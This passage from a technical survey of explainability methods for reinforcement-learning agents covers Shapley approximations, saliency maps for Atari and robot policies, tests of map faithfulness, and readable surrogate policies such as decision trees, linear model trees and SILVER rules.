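where K is the number of coalitions of the same size. If the fit includes every coalition and the coefficients must add up to the total, they are exactly the Shapley values. With 16 features, a coalition of one weighs 3,432 times as much as a coalition of eight, because a feature's effect is easiest to isolate when almost everything else is absent or almost everything is present. In practice kernel SHAP samples the coalitions, so its results vary between runs as LIME's do.

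Both methods start again for every state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train networks that can explain any state in a single pass. For behaviour, the method has three steps:

1. Train one network to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with some features masked. Many states look the same after masking, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is the coalition function.
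2. Train another network to output an attribution for every feature, using the same weighting of coalitions as kernel SHAP.
3. Spread any remaining difference equally over the features so that the attributions add up.

Outcomes need one more network, which estimates the return for each combination of explained state and coalition.

They measured the error in a version of Mastermind, the code-breaking game, with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each type of network they tested. This is reassuring but not decisive, because a mean squared error of 0.01 would mean a typical error of 0.1, which is as large as y's whole attribution for behaviour in the grid example. Errors in the first network also carried over into the attributions.

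In larger versions of the game, the amount of training hardly grew:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates for the coalition network | Updates for the attribution network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The training figures show that training stabilises, but not that the attributions are right. Nobody can compute the exact values for comparison, because with 36 features each explanation would need about 69 billion coalitions. A low training loss shows only that the attribution network matches the coalition network, which may be wrong. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing time.

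A variant drops the coalition network. Whenever training requires v(C), it draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output in that state. Single draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates. In the small game, the variant halved the total training and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values.

The explanations also have to be updated as the policy changes. When Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside a learning agent, the error in the explanations jumped as the agent improved. It stayed fairly low only when they updated the explanation networks at least ten times for each policy update.

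All of these experiments used discrete states. With continuous readings such as cart-pole's, almost no two visited states share an exact value, so conditioning on a feature leaves nothing to average over. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the visited distribution, but any error in that model would affect every attribution. For inputs with thousands of features, Beechey and colleagues suggest treating groups of features as single players. With images, the attributions would then depend on the choice of superpixels, as LIME's do.

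## Saliency maps for agents that see images

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over it with the highest scores brightest. Exact Shapley values require too much computation for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari network, so most maps for image-based agents use scores that require less. Each kind of score measures something different, so two maps of the same frame can disagree even when both are correct.

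### Gradients, patches and blurs

The saliency map that needs the least computation uses the gradient of the Q-value. For the chosen action a, pixel i gets the slope ∂Q(s, a)/∂sᵢ, and one backward pass computes all the slopes. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, interpret these slopes as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the Q-value. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes, and a ball in a video game is either there or not. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, towards changes with no physical meaning.

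Occlusion makes a larger change. It slides a patch of n by n pixels over the image, fills it with one colour, such as black, and measures how far the chosen action's Q-value drops. If I is the original image and I′ the image with the patch, every pixel under the patch gets

S = q(I) − q(I′).

This score measures how much the network's rating of the chosen action would drop if that region were black. An 84-by-84-pixel image contains 1,764 non-overlapping 2-by-2 patches, and each one requires its own run of the network.

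A solid patch removes information, but it also adds a new colour and new edges. To avoid this, Greydanus and colleagues blur the region instead:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole image, and the multiplication works pixel by pixel. The mask M peaks at the chosen point and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The score adds up the changes in the logits z of all the actions:

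S = ½ Σ_a [z_a(I) − z_a(I′)]².

Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, so the score measures how much the policy as a whole depends on precise information about that location. The score has no sign and is not specific to the chosen action. A blur that raises all the logits of a six-action policy by 1 scores 3, even though the action probabilities do not change.

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves. But the ball may also have been missing from the map because the method blurs only the latest frame, and the agent could still get the ball's approximate position from its memory of earlier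 frames.

### Random masks and whole objects

RISE hides many regions at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), who introduced it for image classifiers in *RISE*, start from a small grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability p. They enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the regions near the zeros. After N masks, pixel λ gets

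S(λ) = [1/(pN)] Σ_k q(I × M_k) M_k(λ).

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets this, apart from the smoothing, as the average output when the pixel is visible. An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the overall average rather than zero, so only the differences within a map are informative.

RISE's random masks can reveal objects that substitute for each other, like the cart's two tilt sensors. Suppose firing has a Q-value of 1 if at least one of two enemy ships is visible and 0 otherwise. Covering either ship alone doesn't change the Q-value, so occlusion gives both ships a score of 0, the same as empty sky. With p = 0.5, RISE gives each ship 1 and the sky 0.75. But RISE needs hundreds or thousands of runs per map, and its scores vary with the random masks.

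Iyer and colleagues mask whole objects. Their method finds each object by comparing the screen with stored templates, paints it over in the background colour to produce a state s_o, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a).

The weight w is positive when the object raises the value of the chosen action, as a nearby pellet might, and negative when the object lowers it, as a ghost might. Someone has to supply the templates, but the resulting map shows objects that people can name.

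Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could use these maps by showing 40 participants short Ms. Pac-Man clips, each followed by three maps. Half of the time, the maps came from a different clip. Participants correctly judged whether the maps matched the clip in 61.0% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The task measured only whether people could match maps to clips, which does not require the maps to reflect the agent's reasons.

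### Attention as part of the agent

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, build the map into the policy. A vision network turns the frame into a grid of locations, each with a key vector K and a value vector V. The agent's memory produces a query vector q, and a softmax turns the match between the query and each key into a weight:

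A_ij = exp(q · K_ij) / Σ exp(q · K_i′j′),

where the sum runs over all locations. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives only the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ A_ij V_ij, for each of four queries. The map shows the weights A, so it answers the question of how much each location contributes to that summary.

This design is part of the policy rather than a post-hoc explanation, but it did not reduce performance. The agent's median score over 57 Atari games was 407.1%, where 100% matches a human player. A comparable network without attention scored 284.5%.

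Attention can also highlight empty parts of an image. In Breakout, Mott and colleagues saw attention settle on a point along the ball's path, and the agent moved towards the ball once the ball crossed that point. Occlusion would miss such a point because covering it with the background colour changes nothing, just as SARFA misses empty chess squares.

Mott and colleagues also added a fish to the image in Seaquest, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired, then turned back and fired again when the fish remained. This test is better evidence than a map alone because it shows that the object changes what the agent does.

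They caution that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story" of a decision. One reason is that the vision network mixes neighbouring pixels and earlier frames before the attention step, so a bright location can carry information from elsewhere.

### Testing the maps on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues tested occlusion, the blur method, RISE, SARFA and LIME on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They ran LIME with three ways of dividing the image into superpixels. Before the tests, they tuned each method's settings on ten states, allowing at most three seconds per map.

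The randomisation test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. It replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then does the same to each earlier layer in turn, leaving the later layers randomised. After each step it computes a new map and measures its similarity to the original. A map that reflects the learned weights should change a great deal. One that hardly changes cannot be a good description of the trained policy, though a map that passes the test may still be wrong.

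Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept their edges throughout, probably because the superpixels depend only on the image. More seriously, the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer directly determines the action.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the blur method at a time. Filling the circles with black instead of blurring them made little difference. Replacing the score with the drop in the chosen action's output made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

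The algebra suggests why. If W holds the output layer's weights and a blur changes the activity of the layer before it by Δh, the original score is ½‖WΔh‖². With m actions and independent random weights of mean 0 and variance σ², this averages ½mσ²‖Δh‖², so the map mostly shows how strongly each region affects the last hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses that activity. The chosen action's score uses only one row of W, so it depends on the direction of Δh as well as its size.

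The insertion test measures faithfulness. It starts with every pixel hidden and reveals 84 at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with those the map ranks highest. At each step it records the network's output for the action the agent originally chose. If the map ranks the right pixels first, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large.

Huber and colleagues ran the test with two outputs, the Q-value and the advantage, and hid pixels in two ways, by replacing them with black or with random values. The table shows the best of the five methods on each measure, with the score of randomly generated maps in brackets.

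| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
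| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |

(Some areas are negative because the agents give hidden images strongly negative values.)

No method did well on every measure. SARFA was usually best for the advantage when pixels were blacked out, while occlusion and RISE were better suited to the Q-value. This fits what the methods compute. The on-screen score helps to predict the return but not to choose between actions. In the maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never highlighted the score, while the other methods regularly did.

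For the advantage with random pixels, the random maps beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins are only 0.02, while the standard errors are about 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.13 in Space Invaders, so these results are safer to treat as ties. Even a tie with random maps is a poor result for methods meant to find the pixels that matter.

Much of the variation came from how the test hid the pixels. The table shows the Q-value scores for Ms. Pac-Man with two versions of occlusion.

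| Map | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with random values |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version did well on one test and worse than a random map on the other. This is probably because Atari backgrounds are mostly close to black. A black patch on empty background changes almost nothing, so the background ranks last in importance. But when the test hides pixels with random values, revealing the background removes noise from most of the screen, which can strongly affect the network's output. Blurring did not solve the problem, since it also did well on the test with random pixels and badly on the one with black pixels.

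Matching the patches to the test also removed most of the ties with random maps. With blurring instead of black circles, SARFA's advantage score on random pixels rose to 0.73 in Frostbite, well above the random maps' 0.40. In Space Invaders, SARFA scored 1.02 and occlusion with grey patches scored 1.04, compared with 0.89 for random maps, but these differences are still within the noise.

### Images the policy never saw

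Hiding part of a frame creates an image unlike those in training, just as independent replacement does in Shapley methods. Suppose a driving policy has learned to brake for dark potholes. A black patch over an empty stretch of road makes it brake, and the map then marks the empty road as important. The policy is responding to the dark patch itself rather than to the loss of what it covers.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows an example in which convolutional image classifiers misclassified an image when any small part of it was removed. The networks seemed to be classifying the pattern of the mask. As a result, LIME's explanations could be indistinguishable from random ones.

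*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that hiding random patches of 16 by 16 pixels lowered accuracy faster than hiding the most salient regions first. If the damage came only from losing important content, hiding the salient regions first would have lowered accuracy faster. The paper also examines masks that follow the outline of the hidden object and so reveal its shape.

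Insertion tests have the same weakness. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region revealed on a plain background for a balloon, so they reveal pixels on a blurred background instead. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Another remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model, as *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) does. This brings back the problem with conditioning on visited states. In the lane-marker example, a model trained on ordinary frames would repaint the hidden marker in its usual place, so Policy C's steering command would hardly change. The map would then assign almost no importance to the marker, even though Policy C steers by it alone.

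A simple control is to apply the same mask to unimportant regions of the same size. If that changes the output just as much, the policy is probably reacting to the mask.

### Recent agents and robots

The Atari benchmark used small networks that play one game each, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Recent studies rely less on inspecting individual maps. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average over a fixed set of frames, and track the totals during training. Because the frames stay the same, changes in the totals come from the network's weights, not from an object's size or colour. The totals differed across learning algorithms and reward functions, and these differences corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour. Beylier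 and colleagues also repeated their key results with several saliency methods.

Much of the newest work concerns vision-language-action policies, which control robots. They take camera images, a written instruction and usually readings of the robot's own position as input, and many output several commands at a time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, report that attention in such policies often falls mainly on irrelevant background, and that the robot's commands can follow a similar trend even when the images are completely hidden. They make their own maps with random masks, as RISE does, but they blur the masked regions and score them by the squared change in the commands. They then compute the share of the highest-scoring regions that lies on things that should not matter, such as walls, shadows and distracting objects.

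In experiments, the share of saliency that fell on irrelevant regions predicted how well policies generalised to new conditions, which makes it more useful than a picture of one decision. However, it depends on a person's judgement of what should matter. It also needs to be compared with the share of the image that those regions cover, since a random map would score about 0.7 if they covered 70% of it.

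In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) test whether using gradients improves attention maps. Their method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the policy's output with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and combines them across the network. They compared it with raw attention and with random regions on two sets of simulated tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO. Before each batch of commands, they computed a new map, hid or kept the top-ranked regions, and let the robot act on the altered image. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

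| Test | Random regions | Raw attention, early layers | Raw attention, all layers | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% hidden | 65.8 | 35.4 | 43.6 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept | 12.6 | 22.8 | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO, top 10% hidden | 84.5 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept | 4.8 | 56.0 | 17.0 | 37.0 |

A good map should score low when the test hides its top regions and high when the test keeps only those regions. GRAF-VLA was clearly best on Meta-World, but raw attention from the early layers did better in both LIBERO tests shown. Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA, their own method, on the same kind of test with other random seeds but did not tune raw attention, so the comparison somewhat favours GRAF-VLA.

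Hiding random regions measures how much damage masking does by itself. On Meta-World, hiding a random 30% of the image cut success to 49.2%, so some of the drop measured for any saliency map there comes from the masking. In the same test on LIBERO, success was still 80.5%, but it was only 5.2% when the regions that GRAF-VLA ranked highest were hidden. Masking alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

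Both example recordings also had bright image corners with no connection to the task. Vision transformers, the type of network that processes the images, are known to store information about the whole scene in patches with little content of their own, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bright corners to this. The policy may depend on the information stored in those patches, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that it depends on what the corners show.

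A different test on Meta-World reversed the ranking. Agrawal and colleagues hid the top regions and measured how far the robot's next batch of commands moved, without running the commands. With 20% hidden, the distance was 14.75 for GRAF-VLA and 15.12 for raw attention, and raw attention stayed ahead at 40%, 60% and 80%. A large change in the commands is not always harmful, because the robot may miss a cup by a centimetre or may still reach it by another path.

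In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) score inputs by whether the robot completes the task. They divide each task into three to six phases and treat each type of input (external camera, wrist camera, the robot's position readings and the instruction) in each phase as one player in a Shapley calculation. To evaluate a coalition of players, they rerun the robot from the start with the other inputs replaced, so that early mistakes affect what the robot sees later.

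In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important type of input changed between phases. Replacing the highest-ranked inputs reduced success by 0.810 on the paper's summary scale, compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on immediate changes in the commands and 0.278 for a random ranking. However, a ranking based on removing one input at a time scored 0.780, which was not clearly worse than 0.810.

The rankings were also fairly robust to the type of replacement. Average images, grey, blur and noise gave rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, in contrast to the reversals in the Atari benchmark. This may be because Kim and Park measure the importance of a whole camera rather than a few pixels, which is a much coarser measurement. The method still requires many robot runs. A task with five phases has 20 players, and 128 random joining orders require 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for each type of replacement.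 The results come from one policy in simulation, with phases based on a single successful run per task.

Gradient maps are still common because they take much less computation. *STAR* (2026), which presents a way to steer robot policies, finds that the gradients of an unmodified policy are often weak on the object the robot should handle, or spread over the robot and the background. *See like a Robot* (2026) adds an intervention to its gradient maps. Its policy receives a colour image and a second image that gives the 3D position of each point, and the gradients for the second image were concentrated on the target object. When the researchers hid the 3D positions of the target and the robot, success on eight pick-and-place tasks fell from 52.9% to 42.1%. The policy does use these positions, but it kept about four-fifths of its success without them, presumably because the colour image carries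 much of the same information. The gradient map alone could not have shown how much the policy depended on the 3D positions.

Instructions can be redundant in the same way. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies five vision-language-action policies and one policy without language, using more than 420,000 runs. It finds that changing the instruction affects behaviour less when the images already identify the task. If the only object on the table is a cup, a map may assign the word "cup" almost no importance, but the same policy may depend on that word once there is also a bowl on the table.

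## Replacing a whole policy with a readable surrogate

Saliency maps, like LIME and Shapley values, explain one decision at a time, so anyone who wants to know how a policy behaves in general has to study many of them. Policy distillation tries to describe the whole policy at once by training a simpler model to imitate it. The result is a global surrogate, and producing one takes four steps:

1. Run the trained policy for many episodes.
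2. Record every visited state together with the action the policy takes there.
3. Fit a readable model that predicts the action from the state. This may be a regression or a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on single features that ends in a leaf with an action.
4. Compare the surrogate with the policy.

Researchers usually evaluate a surrogate by its fidelity to the original policy on recorded states and by the return it earns when it controls the agent by itself. The recorded states are usually ones the policy reached, while the return depends on the states the surrogate reaches.

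### Collecting data under the surrogate's control

Suppose a cart-pole surrogate picks the wrong push in one of every 1,000 states that the policy visits, so its fidelity is 99.9%. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would make 0.5 mistakes on average in a 500-step episode. But the first mistake can lead it into states that the policy never visited and its training data doesn't cover. If it then chose wrongly for the rest of the episode, it would average about 107 mistakes and agree with the policy on only 79% of the steps along its own path.

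Decision trees are especially prone to this because their output stays constant beyond the edge of the data. Suppose we record the lane-keeping policy −2p − v while the vehicle stays within 0.2 metres of the middle of the lane. The outermost leaf of a tree might cover every position beyond 0.15 metres and output −0.35, the average command over the recorded states there. If a gust of wind pushes the vehicle 1 metre to the side, the policy outputs −2, but the tree still outputs −0.35.

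The remedy is to let the surrogate choose the actions, record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action the original policy would take there. Repeatedly refitting the surrogate on the old and new data together gradually fills in the states missing from the original data. VIPER (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this for decision trees, and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would reduce the return most, according to the policy's Q-values. The procedure needs a simulator or another setting where the surrogate can fail safely, and it covers only the environment in which the surrogate is trained.

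### A linear model tree for docking a ship

A tree with one fixed output per leaf suits a choice between a few actions, but it needs many leaves to imitate a command that varies smoothly. A linear model tree has a linear formula in each leaf. A ReLU network is also linear within each region of its input space, but the tree's regions are boxes with sides parallel to the feature axes.

*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) applies the idea to a policy that brings a ship to its berth from up to 400 metres away in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, trained with PPO. Its nine input features are the ship's forward and sideways distances to the berth, the error in its heading, three velocities, the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and whether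 the ship has hit anything. The network outputs five commands, which set the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters at the stern and the force of a sideways thruster at the bow.

The algorithm starts with a single leaf and keeps splitting the data at the threshold that gives the best pair of linear fits. It evaluates one split at a time, so it can miss a good split that comes after a seemingly poor one. All five commands share one tree, and each leaf contains five formulas. Gjærum and colleagues limited the number of leaves rather than the depth, so that the tree could grow deeper where the policy's behavior is more complicated, such as near the berth.

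The hardest part for Gjærum and colleagues was getting a balanced dataset. As in VIPER, they let each new tree steer the ship, and then they took more samples from the episodes that ended badly. The final tree had 681 leaves and failed about 3% more often than the policy. The two differed most clearly in episodes where the policy failed, which are the ones an investigator would most want to explain. Gjærum and colleagues suggest alerting a human overseer when the tree and the policy disagree by a large amount.

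A follow-up paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021), fixed the order in which the algorithm may use the features, so that it splits first on position and heading, then on obstacles, then on velocities. This made the trees smaller and more accurate and removed the need for repeated data collection. The table gives the average absolute difference between each tree's commands and the policy's.

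| Command | Any order, 467 leaves | Fixed order, 100 leaves | Fixed order, 312 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, first stern thruster | 11.85 kN | 4.57 kN | 3.55 kN |
| Force, second stern thruster | 9.04 kN | 4.02 kN | 3.33 kN |
| Angle, first stern thruster | 7.9° | 3.43° | 2.46° |
| Angle, second stern thruster | 14.09° | 4.81° | 3.66° |
| Force, bow thruster | 3.84 kN | 1.77 kN | 1.30 kN |

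The 312-leaf tree's average error is about 2% of the range or less for every command. Even so, in two difficult example runs the policy docked successfully while at least some of the trees hit the harbour's edge. The paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which trees did. Errors in single commands can also overstate or understate the effect on the ship. A wrong angle does not matter when the thruster produces no force, but small errors in several commands can add up to a large error in the total force. Gjærum and colleagues therefore also compared the total forces and the torque. The trees' values were similar to the policy's but changed abruptly whenever the ship moved from one leaf's region to another's.

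Only parts of the tree are easier to read than the network. Each of its 312 leaves has five formulas, and each formula has nine coefficients (one for each of the eight usable features, plus a constant), for a total of about 14,000. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that none of their trees is small enough for a person to grasp as a whole.

### Turning leaf weights into attributions

For a single decision, the tree leads to one leaf, and the leaf's formula gives the attribution. If w_f is the weight of feature f and x_f its value, its share in a command is

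I_f = w_f x_f / Σ_j |w_j x_j|.

If three features contribute +6, −3 and +1 to a command, their shares are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The absolute values of the shares always add up to 1, so they cannot show whether a command is strong or weak, and they do not satisfy completeness.

The formula also leaves out the tests that lead to the leaf. Suppose a tree has a leaf for ships within 5 metres of an obstacle, where the command is always full reverse. The distance to the obstacle determines this command, but the leaf has no feature weights, so the formula attributes none of the command to distance. Gjærum and colleagues recognise this gap but warn that adding the tests to the explanation requires care because trees can contain irrelevant splits.

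Another complication is that the baseline is zero for every feature. For the position features, zero means that the ship is at its berth, and for the obstacle distance it means a collision. Once the ship reached the berth, the tree in the first paper gave most of the credit for all five commands to the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues defend this result on the grounds that those features were still changing, while the distances to the berth were almost constant. But the formula does not measure change, and it gives almost no credit to a distance close to zero, however large its weight. The policy could therefore be actively holding the ship in position without the attribution reflecting it.

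With nine features and five commands, every moment has 45 attributions. Seafarers may have to intervene within seconds, so for them Gjærum and colleagues add up each feature's absolute attributions across the commands and combine the features into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading. The display shows which group matters most but no longer shows the direction of its effect. They had not yet tested the display with seafarers.

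The tree's main advantage over LIME and kernel SHAP is speed. Explaining a decision with the 312-leaf tree takes at most 12 comparisons and about 40 multiplications, with no further queries to the policy. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applied all three methods to the docking policy, and Saulières lists a comparison that found LIME too slow for real-time use. There is less evidence on accuracy. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, a thesis on another control task, found the trees' attributions seemingly comparable to those of SHAP. Such agreement is reassuring about the tree's weights, but the two methods can also agree because they use similar baselines.

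The network still docks the ship better than the trees do. If a tree ever matched its performance, the tree could replace the network, and the formulas in its leaves would be the policy itself. Gjærum and colleagues point this out as a benefit, and it matches Rudin's preference for readable models.

### SILVER's linear rules for two actions

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, build a much smaller surrogate by using Shapley values to decide which states to fit. Their method, SILVER, computes an attribution for every recorded state and treats it as a point with one coordinate per feature. It sorts these points into as many clusters as there are actions, then looks for points about equally far from the centres of two clusters. The policy should be close to switching actions in the states these points represent. A linear regression through those states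 gives the surrogate's rule.

For a cart-pole policy trained with DQN, where x is the cart's position, θ the pole's angle, and a dot marks a velocity, the method produced

f = −0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018.

The surrogate pushes left if f is above zero and right otherwise. Li and colleagues derived similar rules from policies trained with PPO and with advantage actor-critic (A2C), another method that adjusts action probabilities. All three surrogates reached the maximum score of 500 in ten test episodes.

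Li and colleagues also prove that a boundary always separates the two actions' attributions. This follows from completeness. If left is coded as 0 and right as 1, a state's attributions add up to its action's number minus the average over all states. The sum therefore has only two possible values, so it is enough to identify the action whether or not the individual attributions are informative.

In Mountain Car, they report that the rules from PPO and A2C did better than the original policies, but the printed rules do not fit this result. The PPO rule pushes left when 0.35x − ẋ − 0.3 is above zero. With positions up to 0.6 and speeds up to 0.07, this expression never exceeds −0.02, so the car would always push right and could not rock its way out of the valley. The A2C rule has the same problem. Perhaps the coefficients apply to rescaled features. The DQN rule does make sense as printed,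 because near the valley floor it pushes left when the car is moving left and right otherwise. An advantage of such short surrogates is that anyone can check them by hand, since each has only three coefficients.

### More actions and unnamed features

With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so its position no longer indicates which action belongs to it. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* solves this by querying the policy for the action in each boundary state. It applies the method to two Atari games, using a neural network to reduce each image to 16 numbers.

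The method produces one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 for the nine actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions of Road Runner. This is very little data, since a logistic regression for four actions with 16 features can have 68 coefficients, nearly twice as many as the 36 examples used to fit them. Boundary states are also unusual by design, so a surrogate that fits them well may still do badly in the ordinary states that make up most of a game.

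ReShap, from Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary states and instead fits the surrogate to every state recorded while running the policy for 1,000 episodes. It still computes Shapley values to accompany the surrogate, but they don't affect the fit. Unlike VIPER, it collects no data with the surrogate in control.

Qian and colleagues compared three types of surrogate. The decision tree outputs the most common action in each leaf, and the logistic regression has a separate equation for each action. The linear regression has a single equation that predicts the action's number, which they round to the nearest valid number. The table shows the return of each surrogate as a percentage of the original policy's return.

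| Game and training method | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

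The table omits the A2C policies for the two Atari games because each repeated a single action. The Ms. Pac-Man policy took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the Road Runner policy took action 4 in all 278,159. A surrogate that always outputs the repeated action has perfect fidelity and the same return, but its scores don't measure how well the method works.

The large percentages in Lunar Lander should be interpreted with care because they depend on the original policy's score. If the DQN policy had earned 20 points (an invented figure), the logistic regression would have earned 40, the tree 9 and the linear regression −294. The logistic regression and the tree would then be much closer to the DQN policy's score than the linear regression.

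### Why regression on action numbers fails

A linear regression treats action 7 as lying between actions 6 and 8, although the numbers are only labels. In Lunar Lander, action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. Suppose the policy fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half. The least-squares prediction is the average, 2, so the surrogate fires the main engine, which the policy never does in these states. Renumbering the actions would produce a different surrogate for the same policy.

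The equation that Qian and colleagues print for the PPO policy helps to explain the crashes. For an upright lander at a height of 0.5 with no other movement, the predicted action number is

1.81 − 0.575 × 0.5 + 2.69 × (speed of descent).

At a speed of 0.2 the result is 2.06, which rounds to 2, the main engine. At a speed of 0.5 it is 2.87, which rounds to 3, the right engine. The surrogate therefore stops firing the main engine when the lander is falling faster and needs it more. A reader who took the large weight on vertical velocity to mean that the surrogate brakes harder when the lander falls faster would be wrong.

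This problem doesn't arise with only two actions, because no other action lies between 0 and 1, and swapping the two numbers only reverses the signs of the weights. A linear rule can therefore do well in cart-pole and fail in Road Runner. Logistic regression avoids the problem for any number of actions. Linear model trees for the docking ship also avoid it, because a force of 7 kilonewtons lies between 6 and 8.

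### When fidelity and return disagree

For the Lunar Lander policy trained with DQN, the tree chose the same action as the policy in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the policy's return, while the logistic regression earned almost twice as much. Fidelity and performance also diverged in the boundary-state version of the method. In Ms. Pac-Man, its logistic regression for PPO played poorly despite a fidelity of 82.9%. In Road Runner, its tree for DQN outscored the policy with a fidelity of only 54.7%.

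Such results are possible because fidelity gives every state equal weight. In a descent of 300 steps, a surrogate that differs from the policy in 60 steps high above the ground has 80% fidelity and may still land safely by correcting its course later. A surrogate that differs only in the last 10 steps has 97% fidelity and may crash. Weighting states by how harmful a mistake there would be, as VIPER does, reduces this mismatch between fidelity and performance.

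Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the policy. If the surrogate is meant to explain the policy, the logistic regression's return of 198.4% counts against it, because it evidently lacks whatever makes the DQN lander perform badly. Fidelity matters more for explanation, and should ideally be broken down by type of state and compared with the score from always guessing the policy's most common action, which is already 100% for the single-action A2C policies.

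### What a rule about feature 13 explains

The tree for the Ms. Pac-Man policy trained with PPO contains this path: if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, take action 7. The policy took action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that satisfy these conditions, but nobody knows what the three features, which are network outputs, measure. Feature 13 might respond to a nearby ghost, a corner of the maze or a mixture of several things.

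Such a rule shows that three numbers are enough to predict the action in those states, but it leaves out how the network turns 28,224 pixels into those numbers, which is most of the computation. Qian and colleagues had a language model put the rules into words, but its text for this path repeats the thresholds and describes the state as one of high certainty. It would be more useful to move a ghost or remove a pellet and record which features change.

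In Lunar Lander the features are physical quantities, and the rules are much more informative. One path for the PPO policy fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is below −0.1 and the lander is not rotating faster than 0.02 in the positive direction. A person who knows the task can judge whether that rule is sensible.

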